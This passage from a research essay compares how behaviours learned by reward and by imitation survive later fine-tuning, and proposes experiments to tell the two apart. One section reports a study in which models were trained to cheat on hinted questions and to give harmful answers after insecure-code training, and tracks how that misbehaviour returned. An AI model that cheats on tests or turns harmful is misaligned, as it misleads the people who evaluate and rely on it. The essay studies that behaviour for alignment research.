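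This is 1.39 when β is 0.75 and 0.69 when β is 0.5, and it reaches zero only when the old behaviour is gone. Therefore, SFT on new data alone removes the old behaviour completely if it runs long enough, while RL in this analysis keeps it.

However, the RL target is a mixture that already contains the old behaviour in the desired proportion, whereas the SFT data contain only the new behaviour. If a fifth of the SFT data showed the old behaviour, SFT would keep it at a fifth. The contrast is therefore due in large part to the different targets, and not only to the direction of the divergence.

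The simulation also makes old and new behaviour compete for the same probability. In a language model, correct sums and refusals are usually responses to different prompts, so making refusals more likely does not directly take probability from correct sums. Forgetting has to happen through the weights that both abilities share, which the two-hump model leaves out.

### Forgetting by copying style

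*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple classifier with shared weights. Each answer has several wordings, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". The teacher is always right but uses some wordings more often than others, and its most frequent wordings change from task to task. SFT trains the classifier to match the teacher's wording as well as its answer, whereas RL rewards every correct wording equally.

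Training a model to imitate particular wording can make its answers to earlier prompts wrong. Suppose the right answer to an old prompt is "yes", and the model gives each of two "yes" wordings a score of 1 and each of two "no" wordings a score of 0. Later SFT on a new task teaches it to prefer one "no" wording over the other, which changes their scores on the old prompt to 1.5 and −1.5. The model now answers "no" because it outputs the single wording with the highest score, even though the average score for "no" is still 0.

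Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors even when every label is correct. Under the same conditions, RL with exact average updates keeps perfect accuracy if the model starts without a preference between wordings. In their simulations of eight tasks in sequence, with near-exact average updates, RL caused no forgetting, while SFT caused some at every learning rate. With small random samples, RL also caused forgetting, but less than SFT at every matched learning rate.

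The gap in the average updates disappears if the teacher uses all wordings equally often, or if the prompts of each task are centred on zero. The gap is also temporary, because SFT's errors eventually return to zero if training continues with small enough steps. The proof covers only one-token answers in a linear model, so it shows one way that SFT can cause forgetting, but not how much of the forgetting in language models happens this way.

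*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that RL strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. Forgetting then depends on how well the teacher's strategies suit the student. Demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model.

### Differences inside the network

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after each stage of training. RL and preference optimisation left 68.5% to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers, and the changes had almost full rank, unlike LoRA updates.

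Rounding may partly explain the unchanged weights. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a format with so few digits that neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A change of less than half that amount disappears when the weight is rounded. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with a more precise format and got the same performance, but nearly every weight changed. RL therefore seems to make many small changes rather than leave most of the network alone.

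They also compared internal activations on Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. On a measure where 1 means the closest match to the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained OLMo-2-7B on the same maths questions with GRPO and with SFT on another model's solutions. SFT moved the model's outputs further from the starting model's than GRPO did, and more quickly. SFT also changed the weights more, including in the middle layers that earlier research had linked to factual knowledge. The team suspected that these changes explained SFT's larger losses on knowledge tests, but freezing parts of the network gave mixed results. The SFT learning rate was also about 50 times GRPO's, because neither method worked well at the other's rate.

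Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for a circuit, meaning the part of a network that carries out a task. They looked for a small set of attention heads that controlled the model's answers to chemistry questions. The set found in the starting model contained 297 heads, about half the total. After two passes through the training data, the SFT model's set still included 59.0% of those heads and the RL model's included 72.5%.

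The RL model had already been through SFT, so the comparison shows what RL does after SFT, not what it does in place of SFT. The heads compared were those used for chemistry, the new task, so their overlap does not directly measure whether older abilities survived. It suggests that the RL model performed the new task with more of its original components. The RL model also forgot less even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model's in KL divergence, which is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation.

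### The learning rate as a rival explanation

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match the token probabilities of larger teachers, changing only whether the teacher or the student wrote the training answers. At a learning rate of 0.00001, average scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Who wrote the answers made little difference at either rate. The share of nearly unchanged weights also depended mainly on the learning rate and was 85% to 90% at the lower rate and 52% to 60% at the higher one. These results challenge the explanation based on on-policy data, but they do not test the effect of reward, because no model in the comparison learned from one.

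Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited Chen and colleagues' most severe case, in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU questions. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task, similar changes lowered new-task accuracy by about one point but preserved nine more points of older ability.

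These results suggest that ordinary tuning choices cause much of the apparent difference between SFT and RL. They are not conclusive, because Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the learning rate and still found better trade-offs for RL. But anyone who compares an RL model trained at a low learning rate with an SFT model trained at a high one may be measuring the effect of the learning rate.

### Which behaviour has to survive

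Suppose a model knows arithmetic, then learns to refuse dangerous requests, and then trains on cooking questions. Most of the studies above would measure how much arithmetic survives the refusal training, whereas a retraining test measures how much of the refusal behaviour survives the cooking training. A training method could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because a small change to the weights may disturb little else but be easy to erase.

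Experiments with several tasks in a row come closer to the second measure. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when they learned tasks one after another through RL, but forgot catastrophically when they learned them through SFT. In *RL Forgets!*, however, vision-language models lost skills learned through RL when they trained with RL on further tasks, chosen to be recent and unfamiliar to the model. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to teach a model science and then tool use. The settings of the tool-use stage alone determined whether the science skill survived or collapsed. A provenance test instead needs two models that learn the same behaviour by different methods and then receive identical further training.

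### Two opposed predictions

The comparisons of SFT and RL support opposing predictions about how quickly a reward-trained behaviour would fade under further fine-tuning. It might fade faster than an imitated one because it lies closer to the starting model, or more slowly because it uses circuits the model already had, which later training is less likely to disturb.

A simple calculation shows how both could be reasonable. Suppose the original training moved the weights a distance *d*, and each later step moves them a distance *s*. Let *c* be the cosine between the later steps and the direction straight back to the starting weights. If the behaviour weakens in proportion to the distance covered on the way back, then

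$$\text{share of behaviour lost per step}\approx\frac{s\,c}{d}$$

If *s* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, a reward-trained model with *d* = 1 loses half the behaviour after 500 steps, and an imitation-trained model with *d* = 4 loses half after 2,000. But if the reward-trained behaviour relies on circuits that the model also needs for the later data, fewer of the updates will point back toward the start. If *c* falls to 0.01 for that model, it takes 5,000 steps to lose half the behaviour, longer than the imitation-trained model. The existing comparisons give some evidence about *d* but almost none about *c*.

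| Argument | Initial slope of the reward-trained model | Final plateau of the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter distance to the starting model | Steeper than for the imitation-trained model | Near zero and reached sooner; the imitation-trained model may still be above it when the run ends |
| Use of existing circuits | Shallower | Higher, because the later data keep those circuits in use |

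One paper favours the distance argument. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes the weights much more than RL does in every layer, and suggests that this is why SFT after RL erases what the model learned from RL. On this view, larger updates overwrite smaller ones, and the result might reverse if RL made the larger updates. The circuit comparison by Rojas Nunez and colleagues gives the other argument only weak support, because its RL model had already been through SFT.

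The distance argument also depends on how later training moves the weights. If the steps are roughly fixed in size, as with Adam, a model with less distance to cover returns to its start sooner. If the pull toward the start were proportional to the distance, as in the spring comparison, *s* would grow with *d* and both models would cover the same share of their distance per step.

Close behavioural matching weakens the distance argument further. If each answer to a set of prompts has the same probability under two models, both are equally far from their shared starting model on those prompts in KL divergence. A reward-trained model could then be closer to the starting model only on other prompts or in its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' models matched in accuracy but not in their full output probabilities, so their KL divergences could still differ. Deciding between the two predictions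 therefore requires direct tests on closely matched models.

### A test might detect the data and not the reward

If on-policy data explain why RL stays close to the starting model, imitation of similar data should have the same effect. Several results support this. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL model's answers preserved old abilities as well as RL did. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers collected during an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own selected answers left most weights unchanged, as RL did.

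In such cases imitation and reward training differ little. A developer might sample refusals from a model, keep the good ones and train on them with SFT. This uses an imitation loss, but the selection works like a reward of 1 for the answers kept and 0 for the rest. If the developer collects new samples at every step, this is the simpler RL method that Shenfeld and colleagues tested, which ignores wrong answers.

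A retraining test that separates typical SFT models from typical RL models might therefore detect whether the training answers resembled the model's own, not whether anyone scored them. It could mistake a model that imitated a close relative for a reward-trained one. To separate the two explanations, a tester could add a third model, trained with SFT on answers close to its own but not selected by score. All three models would need similar learning rates, or the test might detect only the difference in those rates.

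## Comparing imitation-trained and reward-trained models that behave alike

Nobody appears to have published a full test of the two predictions on closely matched models. In the discussion of the 15 planted behaviours, the reader who suggested that behaviours learned from a model's own samples might last longer also pointed out that existing work on forgetting is not direct evidence for this. One of the researchers replied that they doubted it matters much whether a model samples its answers during training or beforehand. De la Fuente and Conmy limit their conclusions to SFT. Several experiments come close to a full test, and one includes a nearly matched pair of models.

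### Suppressing bad behaviour by imitation or by reward

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, suppressed the misbehaviour with either SFT or the RL method GRPO, and then trained the models further to see whether it returned. Both methods used the same prompts and number of weight updates. The team was looking for lasting ways to suppress misbehaviour and did not try to match the models' outputs, but in one case the outputs were close.

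In that case, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The cheating rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but answers with the hinted wrong option when given one. It was 70.3% before suppression. The SFT data were 1,000 hinted questions with correct reasoning by GPT-5. Under GRPO, the model wrote four answers to each question and received +1 for each right answer and −1 for each hinted one. The table gives averages over three runs.

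| Measure | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without hints, after suppression | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy with hints, after suppression | 51.1% | 50.8% |
| Cheating rate, after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| After 500 further examples of cheating | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| After 2,000 further examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples instead | 11.1% | 12.4% |

The two methods gave almost the same result under both kinds of retraining. This is the best available evidence on the central question, and it shows no effect of the training signal, but it is weak. With only three runs per method, the results are compatible with a true gap of about six percentage points in either direction. The comparison covers only three averages on 200 questions, not the probabilities of individual answers. Measurements were also infrequent, so the experiment might not have detected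 one model starting to cheat again sooner than the other.

In a second experiment, safety training with reward seems to have withstood further fine-tuning better than imitation alone. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to 29.5% of unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored. To suppress this, they used 500 general safety examples written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, either for SFT alone or for a short SFT stage followed by GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers. The rate of harmful answers fell to 3.8% with SFT and 3.2% with GRPO. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, it rose to 14.8% for the SFT model and 6.3% for the GRPO model. The original GPT-OSS-20B reached 26.5% after training on the same 18,000 examples.

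That gap is much larger than the variation between runs, but the two models were not well matched. Before retraining, their average alignment scores were 81.1 and 85.6 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the reward and then judged the results. When He and colleagues used Qwen3-235B as the judge, the SFT model started at 8.3% and the GRPO model at 1.4%, and both rose by about five points, so by its scores the whole gap existed before retraining. With a third judge, the GRPO model's rate rose more than the SFT model's. A tester who wants to match two models should therefore use a judge that had no part in training either of them.

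The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the answers' source, because the SFT model copied another company's model while the GRPO model learned partly from its own answers. There was hardly any gap on the smaller Qwen3-8B, where plain GRPO and a variant of SFT both kept harmful answers at or below about 2% through 30,000 examples of insecure code.

### Practice at recovering from mistakes

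He and colleagues also tested whether suppression lasts longer if the model practises recovering from bad answers. In PEARL, their variant of GRPO, the model sometimes has to continue from a truncated bad answer and gets a reward if it recovers. They compared PEARL with SFT on written recoveries from similar truncated answers. The insecure-code figures for GRPO and PEARL are for versions that began with a short SFT stage.

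| Method | Practice at recovering | Cheating after 2,000 examples of cheating | Harmful answers after 18,000 examples of insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| SFT | Yes | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | No | 36.3% | 6.3% |
| GRPO (PEARL) | Yes | 21.8% | 1.7% |

Practice at recovering helped the reward-trained model a great deal but the imitation-trained model very little. One possible reason is that every written recovery began with the same sentence, which may have taught a narrow habit, while the GRPO model found its own ways to recover. PEARL also started with a lower cheating rate, 2.0% before retraining compared with 8.4% for SFT with recoveries.

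For provenance, the more important comparison is between models trained on reward. After retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating, models from two GRPO recipes differed by 14.5 percentage points, while ordinary SFT and ordinary GRPO models differed by less than one point. From these retraining curves alone, an auditor could tell whether a model had practised recovering from mistakes under GRPO far more easily than whether it had learned from reward at all.

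Another difficulty is that the cheating rate after further fine-tuning can reflect the new data and almost nothing about how a model was trained before, as it did for Qwen3-4B. GRPO without an initial SFT stage failed on this model, leaving it with a cheating rate of 74.8%, compared with 3.9% for SFT. After further fine-tuning on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rates were 5.2% and 4.5%, respectively.

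### Retraining experiments with looser matches

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on a spatial reasoning task with either SFT or GRPO. They then took out each model's vision encoder, which turns an image into internal activations, and retrained it. The SFT model's encoder still performed worse than the original pretrained encoder, while the GRPO model's performed about as well as the original.

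The two encoders did respond differently to retraining, but the models shared only a starting point and a task, and the published summary does not report that their outputs were matched. The experiment also measured lasting damage to general vision, not how long the new spatial skill survived. The result is consistent with evidence that RL disturbs older abilities less, but it does not show that skills learned through RL are harder to remove.

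A model can also respond differently to retraining because it has had more of the same training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. The two versions scored 15.2% and 15.8% on a maths benchmark. When the team then trained both with RL, the 32-pass version improved less, and its weights moved less despite larger gradients.

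Both versions had learned by imitation, so the difference reflects the amount of SFT. A tester could also have detected it without retraining by measuring entropy (how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), which was 0.184 in the 2-pass version and 0.024 in the 32-pass version. Liu and colleagues call the slower learning a loss of plasticity. In a retraining test, it could make a behaviour look firmly established when the model is just slow to learn anything new.

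In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) started RL from many points along an SFT run. Their models learned a card game that requires combining four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. With a Llama model, accuracy under the changed rule peaked at the 140th SFT checkpoint and then fell, even though accuracy under the original rule kept rising. RL restored some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started between the 420th and 1,200th checkpoints, and it never raised accuracy above the earlier peak.

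The models shared a base model, SFT data and an RL recipe, but they received different amounts of SFT and already behaved differently before RL began. Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the mix of rewards. RL worked when a model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems, and became unstable when nearly all its answers were right or nearly all were wrong. A retraining test that uses reward therefore needs a task on which neither model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

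### Similar models that nobody has retrained

Google DeepMind has two pairs of models that would suit a larger test. In June 2026, its interpretability team reported training the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture. The team compared these with the production models, which had also gone through other stages such as RL. The SFT-only and production versions scored much the same on refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, handling ethical dilemmas, recognising that they were being tested, and cheating on a coding task. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT, but warned against assuming the same of other model families.

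The team did not report fine-tuning either version further. The pairs suit such an experiment because the two versions of each model are at commercial scale, share the same pretraining, and score alike on a wide range of tests. If the production version kept refusing for longer under the same further training, its later training stages must have strengthened the refusals without changing the scores.

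Even so, this would compare SFT with SFT followed by other training, not imitation with reward. If Google DeepMind is right about where the behaviour comes from, both versions learned to refuse mostly through SFT. One reader suggested that the company's safety RL might be ineffective, in which case the two versions could respond alike because RL had changed little. Another asked whether the SFT data and settings were exactly those used for the production models. Someone running the test would need to know that and to compare the models' probabilities as well as their scores.

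Thinking Machines' RL-trained maths model and its distilled copy are a much closer match, so retraining both would be a useful first experiment. It would cover only one skill and one pair of models.

In September 2026, another group reported fine-tuning three base models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each in three ways on the same mix of ordinary and safety prompts: SFT on plain answers, SFT on answers with written reasoning, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. They then identified the direction in each model's activations that corresponds to refusal. In all three families, the directions from plain SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

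The group attributes this to the training objective, but both kinds of SFT use the same loss, so the difference between them must come from the text the models learned to write. The content of the demonstrations seems to have changed the refusal mechanism more than the choice between imitation and preference optimisation did. The group left out online RL because a model that samples its own answers no longer trains on the same data as the others. They also did not match refusal rates or retrain the models, so it is unknown whether the different mechanisms would fade at different speeds.

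### Reward and retention in human movement

Research on human movement offers a precedent for the idea that reward makes learning last. In a typical experiment, a person moves a cursor toward a target while the computer rotates the cursor's path, and learns to compensate by aiming to one side. When the feedback stops, the correction gradually fades.

Shmuelof and colleagues reported in 2012 that, once people's performance had levelled off, they retained the correction better if they kept practising with feedback that showed only success or failure than if they continued to see the full size and direction of their errors. Galea and colleagues reported in 2015 that rewarding people with money during learning improved retention, while punishing them sped up learning without the same benefit to retention. People who perform equally well at the end of practice can therefore differ in how long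 they retain what they learned.

The analogy with language models is loose. People in both studies also learned from seeing their errors, so the experiments resemble RL after SFT, or a mixture of the two, more than RL alone. An error signal is also quite different from a demonstration because it shows how far a person's own attempt missed. Even the error-based groups therefore learned from their own actions, as a model does in RL.

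The experimenters tested memory by withdrawing feedback and watching the correction fade, but a language model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. People may also use partly separate brain systems to learn from errors and from rewards, while SFT and RL both use gradients to change the same weights. The human results make the hypothesis worth testing but don't show how large the effect would be in a model.

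### A decisive experiment

The experiment should start with a model that occasionally shows the behaviour, for example by refusing 10% of dangerous requests, so that RL has something to reward. The experimenter trains this model with RL, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model to reproduce the RL model's full output probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate an RL model forgot no more than the RL model did, and concluded that forgetting depends on the learned distribution, not the algorithm. If the same is true of how long a behaviour lasts, the RL model and its imitator should lose their refusals at the same rate.

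The two models must match in more than their final answers. The experimenter should measure the KL divergence between them on ordinary requests, dangerous requests, and dangerous requests where the model must continue from the start of a harmful answer. Two models that always refuse immediately could still differ in that last case. A reasonable tolerance is the divergence between two copies of the same RL model trained with different random seeds.

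The models in this pair also differ in that one is a copy of the other. To check whether that matters, the experimenter can train another model on written refusals and copy it in the same way. If the copy loses its refusals faster than the original in both pairs, copying, not reward, explains the difference.

The experiment also needs to separate reward from the source of the answers, which takes four kinds of model.

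| How the model learns | From answers it samples during training | From answers collected beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| By copying a teacher | On-policy distillation | SFT on the teacher's answers |
| From scores | Online RL | SFT on the starting model's answers, weighted by score |

If the source of the answers matters, the columns should differ after retraining. If reward matters, the rows should differ. All four models need the same outputs, which is difficult to arrange because a score does not specify how an answer should be worded. A KL penalty solves this in principle. If *r* is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ is the starting model, then the best possible policy is

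$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a refusal earns 1, compliance earns 0 and β is 0.2. Each refusal then becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to each compliant answer, so a model that started at 10% refusals ends at 94.3%. To collect imitation data with the same target, the experimenter can sample answers from the starting model, keep every refusal, and keep one in 148 of the compliant answers. All four methods can then aim for the same probabilities.

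This arrangement also shows how little "reward" may mean once the target is fixed. For any policy π, on a given prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

RL with a KL penalty maximises the left side. The first term on the right is constant, so maximising the left side is the same as minimising the divergence from π to the target π*. On-policy distillation can minimise this divergence directly, with π* as the teacher. The two methods then have the same average gradient, up to a constant factor, but different noise, because RL gives one score for a whole answer while a teacher can score each token. Any difference after retraining between models trained these two ways would therefore come from how noisy or detailed the feedback was. The main contrast left to test is the source of the answers.

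### Equalising the other factors

Every model in the experiment should use the same data order and optimiser, and either all should use LoRA or all should use full training, since these choices can affect how long a behaviour lasts. Some factors are harder to equalise because they depend on the training method. For example, RL often leaves a model closer to its starting point, so the experimenter should run the comparison twice, once with each method tuned as developers normally tune it and once with the models matched on distance from their starting points.

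The amount of training also needs attention. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyse an idealised learner that counts how often its environment has rewarded following a rule and how often it has rewarded breaking it. With one added to each count at the start, the learner breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{1+\text{rewards for breaking}}{2+\text{all rewards}}$$

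Suppose one learner has received 8 rewards for following a rule and none for breaking it, while another has received 89 for following it and 9 for breaking it. Both break the rule 10% of the time. After ten more rewards for breaking it, the first breaks it 55% of the time and the second 18%. Both learned from reward and their outputs were identical before the extra training, but the second changed less because it had already received more rewards.

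Brennan and colleagues also consider a learner with limited memory, which moves its probability a tenth of the way toward each new outcome. It retains only its current probability, so two such learners at 10% would both reach 69% after the same ten rewards. Even after unlimited practice at following the rule, this learner would break it more often than not after seven rewards for breaking it. A retraining test could reveal the amount of past training in the first kind of learner but not in the second. Experiments are needed to determine where language models fall between these two cases.

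In the same analysis, raising the number of rewards for following the rule from 10 to 1,000 also raises the number of opposing rewards needed to reverse the counting learner's habit from 10 to 1,000. But the number needed to make a single observed violation likely rises only from 4 to 37. A test that stops at the first violation would therefore show a much smaller difference than one that measures how long the model takes to lose half the behaviour.

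The experimenter should retrain many models of each kind, both on unrelated data and on data that oppose the behaviour, and measure them often early in retraining. Finally, someone who does not know the models' histories should classify them. These models should come from recipes that were not used to set the classification rule, because a rule that works only on new seeds of a familiar recipe would be of little use to an auditor. A second classifier should use only the models' outputs from before retraining, since there is no reason to retrain if it does as well as the retraining test. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, such a classifier could have used entropy to separate the two versions.

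### Classifying a single model

A clear difference between two groups of models may still say little about any one model. Suppose, as an invented example, that imitation-trained models take 200 retraining steps on average to lose half of a behaviour and reward-trained models take 300. In both groups the times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 150 steps. (This is a simplification, since it gives about 9% of the imitation-trained models a negative time.)

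With 100 models in each group, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 21 steps, so a true gap of 100 steps would be almost impossible to miss. The natural rule for classifying a single model is to call it reward-trained if it takes more than 250 steps, the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is only 50 steps, or a third of a standard deviation, from either average, so the rule is right 63% of the time when both kinds are equally common, compared with 50% for guessing. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rule beats guessing at the 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 90 held-out models.

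Averaging several retraining runs of the same model reduces only the variation that comes from retraining. Suppose that differences between models with the same kind of history contribute a standard deviation of 120 steps and the randomness of each retraining run contributes 90, for a combined standard deviation of 150. Averaging nine runs cuts the retraining part to 30 steps but leaves the differences between models unchanged, so accuracy rises only from 63% to 66%. Further runs would add less than one percentage point.

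A yes-or-no rule also discards information, because a model that takes 600 steps is stronger evidence for reward training than one that takes 260. The likelihood ratio keeps this information. It compares how probable a result *t* is under each history, and it multiplies the odds that the auditor started with:

$$\frac{P(\text{reward}\mid t)}{P(\text{imitation}\mid t)}=\frac{p(t\mid\text{reward})}{p(t\mid\text{imitation})}\times\frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{imitation})}$$

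In this example the likelihood ratio is e^((*t* − 250)/225). A model that takes 400 steps gives a ratio of about 1.9. An auditor who began with even odds should then put the probability of reward training at 66%, while one who began at 20% should put it at 33%. A model that takes 600 steps gives a ratio of 4.7, which would raise those probabilities to 83% and 54%.

An auditor could combine several tests by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the results are independent once the kind of training is known. The results of two retraining tests on the same model usually aren't independent. For instance, a model that learns slowly would probably keep its refusals longer on both cookery questions and maths problems, so multiplying the two ratios would count its slow learning twice.
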